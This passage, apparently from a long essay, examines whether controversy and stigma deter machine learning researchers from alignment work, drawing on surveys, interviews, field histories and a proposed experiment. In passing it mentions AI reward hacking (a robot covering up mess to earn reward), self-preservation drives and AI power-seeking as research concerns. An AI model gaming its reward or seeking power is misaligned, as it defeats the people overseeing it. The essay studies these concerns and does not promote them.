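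Intimidation did seem to affect what people felt able to say. About 93% of the animal researchers could freely discuss ethical concerns with colleagues or superiors at their own institution. But 73% of all respondents agreed that polarised views made it hard to voice a nuanced opinion, such as support for most animal research with reservations about some of it. A machine learning researcher who likes the field but worries about its direction holds a similar kind of opinion. If protests polarise the debate further, that researcher may still discuss the worry with colleagues but not sign a public letter or put "alignment" on a grant application.

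### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Alignment's founders made startling predictions long before they had experiments to show, and two older fields began the same way. Luke Muehlhauser examined both in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) because they seemed comparable to the young field of AI risk research. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and describes this part of the investigation as quick and impressionistic.

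Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures once medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by 2017 only about 250 people had undergone it. The closest scientific field is cryobiology, the study of how cold affects living things, but in 1982 the Society for Cryobiology changed its bylaws so that it could refuse or expel members who froze the dead in anticipation of reviving them.

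Weak evidence was a large part of the reason. Nobody had come close to reviving a frozen human, and companies were charging customers for the attempt. But a scientific society doesn't usually need a bylaw against a bad hypothesis, since reviewers can reject the papers. Cryobiologists worked on preserving blood, embryos and organs, and the public could easily confuse them with people who froze corpses. Sociologists call this sort of exclusion boundary work, meaning scientists' efforts to show who is and isn't one of them.

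Exclusion can also keep a field's evidence weak. Researchers who can't present at the main conference don't get criticism from the people best able to find their mistakes, and they struggle to recruit anyone with the right training. After twenty years the field looks as amateurish as its critics said it was, and it's hard to tell how much of that would have happened anyway.

Molecular nanotechnology had a more eminent opponent in Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines, called assemblers, that would build almost anything by placing molecules one at a time. Some could copy themselves, and Drexler warned that runaway copies might destroy the living world. Smalley objected that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to work in so small a space and too sticky to let go of the atoms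 they held. Drexler answered that his proposal needed no such fingers, and that enzymes and other molecular machines in living cells already do precise chemistry.

Smalley and Drexler's public exchange in 2003 was partly about chemistry and partly about fear. Smalley closed it by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Smalley had also been a leading advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme. The programme was then spending heavily on chemistry and new materials and gave little support to Drexler's ideas. Its supporters had a financial reason to keep their distance from him, because voters who associated nanotechnology with runaway machines might not want to pay for it. They also had a scientific reason, since nobody had built an assembler or shown in the laboratory how to begin. Both were reasons to keep their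 distance, so we can't tell from that decision which was stronger.

Muehlhauser partly blames the advocates. In both fields they sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, whose help they most needed. Some of those scientists also resented the publicity and believed it had brought in undeserved funding. On his account, the hostility came from association, weak evidence and competition for funding, and the advocates could have reduced it without giving up their predictions.

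Alignment has repeated some of this history. Its early advocates also wrote for a general audience first, and telling machine learning researchers that their life's work may end in catastrophe is a harsher criticism than most chemists heard from Drexler. But researchers can now test many alignment claims on existing AI systems, whereas chemists had no assembler to examine and cryobiologists had no revived patient.

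DNA nanotechnology, which uses strands of DNA as a building material, developed under the same "nano" label without anything like this hostility. Ned Seeman worked on it for about 20 years, producing impressive structures with no practical use. By the early 2000s the techniques were good enough to make small walking devices and folded shapes, and many other groups joined in. Seeman may have chosen an easier problem, since DNA strands pair up by themselves, whereas an assembler would have to put each piece in place. His success therefore may not show that patient laboratory work is more effective than publicity.

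## What machine learning researchers say in surveys and interviews

Machine learning researchers have answered surveys about AI risk since 2016, and their answers are more direct evidence about them than the behaviour of biologists is. Such surveys can measure whether researchers believe the risk is real, whether they support safety research, or whether they are willing to do it and be seen doing it. A professor may think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, agree that society should spend more on preventing one, and still advise a student to pick another thesis topic. Researchers risk nothing by stating a belief or supporting more research in an anonymous survey, so stigma would mostly affect the advice to the student, and researchers have hardly ever been surveyed about anything like that.

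### Belief and support since 2016

AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the timing and risks of advanced AI, surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the results. Respondents imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. In all three years, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

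Researchers' support for AI safety research changed more than their beliefs did. The share who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two leading conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and also found that a strong majority favoured prioritising safety research.

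AI Impacts ran its last two surveys in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, before and after a bad year for alignment's reputation. In between, FTX collapsed and a widely signed public statement brought the risk of extinction into the news. If these events had put many researchers off, support for safety research should have dropped. Given how many people answered the question about safety research (263 and 1,329), the change in support plausibly lies between a fall of about 4 percentage points and a rise of about 8, so a large loss is unlikely. But ChatGPT also came out between the surveys, and it may have hidden some of the damage by making safety research seem more urgent. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance did fall, from 48% to 38%.

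People who think AI is very dangerous don't always support safety research. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) points out that they may think the situation is hopeless. Support for "AI safety research" also doesn't always mean support for alignment. AI Impacts defined the term as any research aimed mainly at reducing the potential risks of AI, so someone could want more work on biased hiring software and still dismiss alignment.

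One set of questions came closer to measuring willingness. Respondents read a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher and textbook author, that a highly capable AI would follow its instructions to the letter even where people had meant something else. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. A researcher who thinks a problem is important but too hard to make progress on has a good reason to work on something else, whatever the problem's reputation.

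The 2023 survey also asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public. Even so, the figure is discouraging for alignment researchers, because a colleague who hears them voice the same concerns may assume that they don't understand the technology either.

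### What worries researchers most

Researchers sound much less concerned about extinction when they can name their own worries. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers who had recently published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses 4,260 completed surveys and reports that only 3% of respondents named existential risk, 4% named alignment and control, and 11% named malicious use, the most common answer.

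O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. They criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put a probability on human extinction, because they think this hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. But the two results are compatible. A person can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts found much the same ranking when it asked about 11 scenarios in 2023. 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern.

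The 3% also depends on how finely the UCL team sorted the answers. It used separate categories for existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these cover at most 12% of answers, and probably less, because one answer could count in several categories. The team also split worries about how people use AI into four categories, which together made up nearly 25%. Under any reasonable grouping, only a minority of answers raise alignment's concerns, but 3% understates how common they are.

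Hype worried more researchers (5%) than existential risk did. One respondent complained about people who overhype AI or see it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Much of this annoyance is presumably with companies' marketing, but extinction forecasts may sound like the same exaggeration, especially to people who doubt that AI is heading towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The same forecasts could interest researchers who expect AGI. Of the researchers who did not think AGI was inevitable, 10% were most worried about hype and 1% about existential risk or alignment. Among those who did think it inevitable, the figures were 2% and 5%.

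Few of the researchers seem hostile to discussing risk itself. A fuller report on the survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025) found that researchers think it is more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, according to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues. That should leave room for alignment if its proponents can present it as part of ordinary work on making AI useful.

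AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon". AI Impacts does not appear to have published them since, so no large survey shows how researchers reacted to the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 or to the recent protests and violence.

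### Who answers the surveys

The associations that put people off alignment may also put them off surveys about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

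Nobody knows how many others did the same, but about 86% of those invited did not take part. Suppose that 70% of participants wanted more safety research, as AI Impacts found, but only 40% of everyone else did. Support among all the invited researchers would then be

*(0.14 × 70%) + (0.86 × 40%) ≈ 44%.*

In 2016, AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions of AI risk from affecting whether they started its survey, by offering money and mentioning only "progress in the field" in the invitations. Three-quarters of those who agreed to take part reached the question about good and bad outcomes. In 2023, the groups that Grace and colleagues compared mostly responded at similar rates. But a neutral invitation hides less of a survey's subject once the survey is well known, and Dietterich already knew what the earlier ones had been like. Comparing response rates between groups such as senior and junior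 researchers also can't show whether people who dislike talk of extinction didn't respond.

The UCL survey has the same difficulty. The team invited 99,516 people, analysed answers from about 4% of them, and acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. Findings that appear in both the UCL and AI Impacts surveys, such as the high ranking of misinformation, are the most trustworthy because the two teams approached the subject from nearly opposite directions.

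### How much researchers know about alignment

Many researchers may stay away from alignment because they know little about it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Another 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a fellowship programme, so the sample isn't purely mainstream.

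Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The safety researchers in the sample barely affect this result, because even if all of them agreed, about 75% of the other respondents did too. But 43% of the sample thought that catastrophic risks from advanced AI were generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have held both views, which are compatible.

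Field also asked how well people knew various technical terms:

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% |
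| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend directly on each other | 41% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, so more had at least heard of it.

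The least concerned people were also the least familiar with these ideas. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* also found that, in AI Impacts' data, researchers who had thought extensively about human-level AI were more sympathetic to alignment. Researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic too, though they usually have the most to lose from choosing an unpopular topic.

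Researchers who have never come across alignment work can't be avoiding it for its reputation, so unfamiliarity is an alternative to stigma as an explanation for why they don't engage with it. The two also call for different responses, since a clear tutorial would help researchers who don't know the ideas but would do little for those who understand them and worry about how a hiring committee would react.

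Field's data can't show why researchers less familiar with instrumental convergence were more likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Stigma can cause unfamiliarity, because someone who thinks of alignment as a doomsday cult is unlikely to read its papers. Concern can also come first, since people read more about dangers they already take seriously. The link is weak, with a correlation of −0.23, so differences in familiarity correspond to only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

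The safety researchers may account for part of even that. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and the sample included about ten safety researchers, who would naturally know the term and worry about AI. About four of those 25 people (15%) trusted the off switch.

Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the jargon for it. Most respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term describes. About two-fifths also reported no real knowledge of empirical risk minimization or Markov random fields, two respectable topics in machine learning. Specialists often know little about neighbouring fields, so only the extra unfamiliarity with alignment terms needs another explanation.

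### Conversations and reading material

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The interviews covered the main arguments for AI risk and the researchers' interest in alignment.

When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is evidence against the idea that stigma makes researchers refuse to consider alignment at all. But few of the people Gates contacted had agreed to talk, and Gates said that friendly people were more likely to agree. There was no comparison group, and people who had enjoyed the conversation may have overstated its influence. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for characteristics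 that would predict which conversations had lasting effects, but described the analysis as messy and gave up on publishing the working.

Field also used an AI model to extract the main reasons researchers gave for doubting alignment from 42 of the interview transcripts, then turned the nine most common into survey statements. These included that AGI is too far away to worry about, that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that safety work wastes time. None of the nine statements is about effective altruism, extreme activists or what colleagues would think.

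This doesn't necessarily mean that researchers reject the arguments and don't much care who makes them. The interviewees had just heard the arguments and naturally responded to them. Few people would tell a stranger that they find a topic embarrassing, particularly if they could also raise a technical objection.

Association does come up in Field's own survey. One participant, after reading a short text about AI, compared its reasoning to "the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used". Ray Kurzweil is a futurist and well-known transhumanist who predicts that humans will merge with machines. The participant made a scientific objection, that extending a trend in computing power doesn't show when machines will think like people. But the comparison with Kurzweil made the criticism much harsher, and it is unclear from the comment how much was argument and how much was association.

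Gates also took part in a pilot study of which introductions to AI safety appeal to researchers. About 28 randomly selected authors from leading conferences read or watched eight introductions, then rated how much they liked each one, agreed with it and found it informative. They rated a series of essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, highest, followed by a talk by Gates about researchers' views of AI and an essay by Sam Bowman, a language researcher who co-wrote the NLP Community Metasurvey. They gave the lowest ratings to Ajeya Cotra's introduction to the alignment problem and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk, although both were popular among effective altruists.

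The readers generally preferred technical material by machine learning researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and they asked for empirical evidence. This fits the idea that researchers judge alignment by the standards of their own field, but the design can't show which feature of a text made the difference. Steinhardt is a machine learning researcher who wrote in a technical style about how AI systems change as they grow. Carlsmith is a philosopher who presented a long argument that AI might seek power and end human control. Their texts differ in author, style, content and closeness to effective altruism.

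A few of the rankings don't fit simple explanations. Gates is not a machine learning researcher, but readers rated Gates's talk near the top, perhaps because people enjoy hearing about themselves. They rated Paul Christiano's talk near the bottom, even though he is a machine learning researcher and the talk was about current technical work. Everyone also read the texts in a set order, so fatigue or the impression left by one text could have affected the ratings of the next.

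Researchers could separate the effect of an author's associations from the effect of writing style by showing everyone the same essay and changing only the author's name and affiliation. If readers liked it less when it appeared to come from an effective altruist organisation, the author's associations would be responsible. To test style, researchers could keep the author the same and compare philosophical and technical versions of the essay.

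### What researchers think their colleagues believe

The NLP Community Metasurvey polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. It allows a partial test for pluralistic ignorance, in which researchers misjudge what their colleagues think. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers whether they agreed with various statements, then had them guess how many of their colleagues would agree. One reason they gave was that junior researchers may avoid a topic they think is important if they believe the community doesn't value it.

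The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who met that requirement:

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| AI could plausibly transform society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
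| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

In 2022, NLP researchers badly misjudged their colleagues' opinions on scaling and other disciplines, so the method can detect pluralistic ignorance when it exists. But on the two statements closest to alignment, their average guess of how many colleagues took AGI or catastrophe seriously was almost exactly right.

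However, the average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are far off. Respondents chose from five ranges, such as 0–20%, and Michael and colleagues used the midpoint of each range to calculate the average. If a third of respondents had chosen the range with a midpoint of 10%, a third 30% and a third 70%, the average would have been about 37%. That is very close to the actual share of the community concerned about catastrophe, but a third of respondents would have believed that share was at most 20%.

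Respondents' guesses about levels of support missed by an average of about 18 to 21 percentage points across the survey, depending on how confident they were, and the most confident group did worst. The average guess about support for government regulation of NLP was only slightly too low, but 31% of respondents guessed between 0% and 20% when the true figure was 41%. People who are unsure also tend to guess near the middle, which makes their average look accurate whenever opinion is evenly divided, as it was on AGI.

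A later survey found no sign that researchers overestimate how dismissive their colleagues are, at least on one controversial subject. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers when AI might be able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain, and what other researchers would predict. The typical guess about colleagues was either accurate or too early, depending on how the survey asked the question. If researchers had overestimated their colleagues' skepticism, their guesses should have been too late. The survey also found that 68% agreed that AI developers should start putting safeguards in place now. The statement didn't specify which risks the safeguards were for, so this result shows only broad support for safety.

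These surveys measured researchers' beliefs, but the career risk comes from how colleagues treat people who act on those beliefs. A professor may know that 36% of the field considers catastrophe plausible and still expect a hiring committee to reject an alignment researcher. A better test would be to ask researchers whether they would think less of a job candidate for working on alignment, and how many of their colleagues they think would. Nobody appears to have published a survey that includes both questions.

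For each person who completed the metasurvey, Michael and colleagues donated $10 to a charity that the person selected. Of the 480 respondents, 165 chose GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism and the most popular of the four options. Those ties evidently did not deter these researchers, but they chose before FTX collapsed, many of them may not have known about the connection, and no colleague would have seen their choice.

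### An experiment on researchers

Nobody appears to have randomly varied an extreme association and measured whether machine learning researchers then engage with alignment, though two of the surveys contain something close to this.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, half of the respondents who rated the priority of AI safety research saw four examples of it, and the other half saw those four plus one about bias in AI. The extra example made no difference to their support. With about 660 people in each half, the test could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. Linking safety research to a more mainstream concern therefore does not seem to increase support much. The result doesn't show how linking it to an extreme concern would affect support.

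Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts and asked about their beliefs before and afterwards. Three were warnings: an essay by Russell about alignment, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario for the near future, and an older essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of technology. The fourth was a news article about AI misuse that avoided AGI and extinction. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but no text clearly changed beliefs more than the others. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that small would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Asking about beliefs beforehand as well makes the comparison more sensitive, but not nearly enough to rule out a small effect. The texts also differed in many ways, and Field did not measure engagement with alignment.

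A proper experiment could show every participant the same abstract of a technical alignment paper, perhaps on detecting deception in language models. Before reading it, each participant would randomly receive one of four introductions:

- nothing about anyone else in the field
- a description of another alignment group that makes cautious claims
- a description of another alignment group that forecasts human extinction
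- a statement that the paper's own lead author forecasts human extinction

Comparing the cautious group with the group that forecasts extinction would repeat the earlier radical flank experiments on machine learning researchers, except that the radical group would make a prediction instead of a demand. The version without another group would show whether researchers respond better to the paper when it appears beside radicals than when it appears alone, which the earlier experiments left open. The last version matters because in alignment the same person often writes the paper and forecasts extinction.

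Participants would then decide whether to download the paper, review a similar one, suggest the topic to a student or put their names on a public list of people interested in it. Half could learn beforehand that colleagues would see their decisions. If the extinction forecast lowered engagement only in public, researchers would probably be worried about their reputations. If it also lowered private downloads and ratings of the paper's soundness, they would probably be treating the forecast as a reason to doubt the work. Asking again some weeks later would show whether any difference lasts once participants remember the two groups less clearly.

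The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. The earlier experiments on the public found that radical tactics raised support for moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference in either direction, each group would need

*2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.14² = 15.68 ÷ 0.0196 = 800 people.*

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection, and the 2 is there because chance affects both groups. The same formula gives very different answers for other effects:

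| True difference (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13 |
| 0.50 | 63 |
| 0.14 | 800 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |

Four groups of 800 would require 3,200 people, somewhat more than AI Impacts recruited in 2023 and fewer than UCL did in 2024. The organisers would have to invite about 23,000 researchers at AI Impacts' response rate, or about 75,000 at UCL's. That is expensive but possible, and the experiment could be part of an existing survey. The invitation would have to avoid mentioning AI risk, or people who share Dietterich's objections would be missing from the results.

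An experiment needs more participants to detect changes in rare decisions. If an effect of 0.14 raised the share of researchers willing to start an alignment project from 5% to 6.6%, detecting the change would take roughly 3,300 people in each group. The experiment should therefore mainly measure smaller steps that more people will take, such as downloading the paper.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that the technical ones tended to place less value on research with human participants. Respondents named time, funding and access to participants as the main obstacles to such research. There may therefore be little interest in studying how controversial associations affect researchers' willingness to engage with alignment, and participants may be hard to find.

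A test of how an author's own forecast affects researchers could start with a much smaller sample. In the earlier experiments, groups with radical aims themselves lost up to 1.1 standard deviations of support. If researchers react nearly that strongly to a paper whose author predicts extinction, a pilot with a few dozen researchers would be enough to detect the effect.

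## What the field's own history and publications show

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest substitute is the record of how machine learning researchers behaved as alignment's associations changed. In the early 2010s, most of them ignored or ridiculed the subject. By the mid-2020s it was a busy research topic, even though its links with extinction forecasts, effective altruism and Elon Musk had become much better known. If those links put researchers off, other influences must have outweighed them.

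### Early ridicule

David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, began a master's degree in deep learning there in 2013, largely out of fear that AI could cause human extinction. Krueger remembers wondering whether the experts had good reasons not to worry and finding that most had never thought about it. When a fellow student asked over drinks what would happen once AI surpassed people, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others reacted as if this were crazy.

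In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI might become far more intelligent than people and then wipe them out. By Krueger's account, the book annoyed nearly all AI researchers, who saw it as ignorant speculation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, said that people "read too much science fiction". Bengio played down the danger on Canadian radio and sent the interview to the research group's mailing list. Krueger objected, and the argument ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

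Krueger believes that researchers engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. If so, an alarming book helped alignment somewhat by provoking people to respond, though emailing an attack on an idea is much less than doing research on it. Bengio became a prominent advocate for reducing the risk only years later, when AI systems were far more capable.

Krueger wrote these memories down in 2026, after Bengio and others had changed their minds, and people easily exaggerate early ridicule once events seem to have proved them right. The email Krueger sent at the time is better evidence. In it, Krueger criticised a research agenda from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, for lacking urgency, and guessed that this was "a deliberate move to gain wider support". But Krueger also described the study of advanced AI's risks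 as "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". Either Krueger was trying to sound optimistic, or the mockery was less universal than it later seemed.

Other researchers remember the same coolness. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics felt the kind of suspicion people have of someone who wants to convert them to a religion. Better experiments would not necessarily remove that suspicion, because it is about motives.

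Some of the resistance probably arose because supervisors are often wary of unproven topics, not because of alignment's associations. Around 2020, Krueger kept meeting students at conferences who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors called it a waste of time. Krueger had heard the same complaint from students in the early days of deep learning, which professors dismissed because they thought it didn't work. Deep learning had no comparable link to doomsday forecasts or effective altruism.

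### Were "safety" and "alignment" toxic words?

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a co-author described the field to readers worried about existential risk. They wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" were "generally toxic words" in machine learning. They said "safety" was becoming more acceptable because researchers associated it with respectable topics such as reliability, but that researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as science fiction.

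A reader objected that this seemed to conflict with AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which many researchers agreed that Stuart Russell's argument about alignment pointed to an important problem. The co-author replied that the judgement rested mainly on Hendrycks's experience, and that surveys don't always capture how people feel about a research area or the people in it. Most respondents had also rated Russell's problem a low priority for now.

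The survey and Hendrycks's impression can both be accurate, since researchers risk nothing by answering anonymously. But his impression came only from his own conversations, and he mostly heard how people reacted to the subject as a whole, so it is hard to tell whether they disliked the word, the arguments or the people involved.

Hendrycks and his co-author also gave a less personal reason for researchers' lack of interest. Machine learning mostly advances through benchmarks, which are standard tests that give each method a score. Once a problem has a good benchmark, many groups can compete for higher scores and publish their results. Much early alignment work was conceptual and had no benchmark, so even a sympathetic researcher would have struggled to turn it into a conference paper.

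Authors can't learn much about stigma from their own rejections either. In 2014 the organisers of the conference now called NeurIPS had two committees independently judge the same tenth of its submissions. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. An alignment researcher whose paper is rejected may therefore blame the subject when the cause was bad luck.

### Presenting alignment as ordinary machine learning

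Whatever researchers really felt, people who wanted them to work on alignment often wrote as though extinction would put them off. The best-known early attempt is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. It presented the subject as one of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed machine learning systems, and used a cleaning robot as its main example. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list its five problems, which the robot makes easy to picture:

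- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for a clean room by covering up the mess.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to check everything it does.
- Safe exploration: it should try new ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: what it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

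*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that AI accidents can be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can make the discussion needlessly speculative. A reader could work on any of the paper's five problems without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Yet Roytburg and Miller connect the same problems to the existential risk literature. They relate negative side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that destroys everything of value to make paperclips, and scalable oversight to the challenge of supervising a superintelligence.

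*Concrete Problems* weakened alignment's association with extinction, but it also made the problems specific enough to study in experiments. Either change could have attracted researchers, so the paper's influence doesn't show how much the association had deterred them.

Four years later, the preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Krueger co-wrote, stated that no technical research agenda known to its authors had yet explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. This is consistent with a taboo on the subject, but also with the view in *Concrete Problems* that researchers could describe the technical work perfectly well without mentioning extinction.

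*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented alignment as one of four engineering problems for machine learning researchers: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering AI systems (alignment), and reducing the dangers of deploying them. In a later post for readers concerned about existential risk, Hendrycks explained that the paper left out a full discussion of that risk because it was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive. The post presented many of the same areas as ways to prevent extinction.

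This is good evidence that a well-connected researcher expected a bad reaction in 2021, but weaker evidence that one would have occurred. The scientists in Kempner's study who removed sensitive words from their grant applications took a similar precaution, and they couldn't know what would have happened without it either. Writing two versions is also risky, because an academic who finds both may suspect that the friendlier one was meant to recruit people.

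### Musk, FTX, Yudkowsky and TESCREAL

Several controversies tied alignment in different ways to people and ideas that many researchers disliked. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these ties changed how much researchers read, cited or worked on alignment.

Elon Musk began warning about AI in 2014 and soon afterwards gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research. In the 2015 argument on the Montreal mailing list, Krueger already felt it necessary to deny that the donation explained the institute's priorities. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on the next generation of AI systems for six months. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) names Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as the March letter's famous signatories. Whatever Musk's donation did to the subject's reputation, it probably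 increased alignment research directly, because some researchers could now get paid for it.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 also affected AI safety's reputation and funding. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had paid for the Future Fund, which gave grants to many AI risk organisations and projects. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) write in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* that the fund dissolved after the bankruptcy but that the community around it was "still going strong". This describes people who were already in the community, and a machine learning researcher who had been considering alignment might have reacted differently.

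FTX's collapse ended its grants at the same time as it caused a scandal, so a drop in alignment research afterward would not have proved that the scandal put people off. Citations would be a better measure, since citing a paper requires no grant. Researchers could adapt the method that Azoulay and colleagues used for retractions by comparing papers funded by the FTX Future Fund with similar alignment papers that had other funding. If citations fell after November 2022 only for the papers the Future Fund had paid for, the donor's disgrace would be the likely reason.

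Eliezer Yudkowsky is harder to separate from alignment than either donor, because the field grew largely out of Yudkowsky's writing. In a March 2023 article for Time magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems, enforced by military strikes on data centres if necessary. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes the article's most notorious passage, in which Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent extinction from AI. A sociologist would call this a radical agenda, but none of the experiments on the public tested an agenda that included violence by governments.

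The "TESCREAL" critique connects alignment with seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym, trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they drive the race to build AGI. Torres and Shazeda Ahmed discussed related work in a May 2024 Tech Policy Press podcast, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The critique concerns the origins of ideas and includes no estimate of how many researchers share its view or have avoided alignment because of it.

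Even with good records of researchers' behaviour, it would be hard to separate the effects of these events. FTX collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. The letter that Musk signed and Yudkowsky's article both appeared in March 2023, and the most prominent endorsement of concern about extinction followed in May. Conference papers take months to write and review, so a yearly count of papers would combine the effects of all these events.

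### The 2023 statement on extinction

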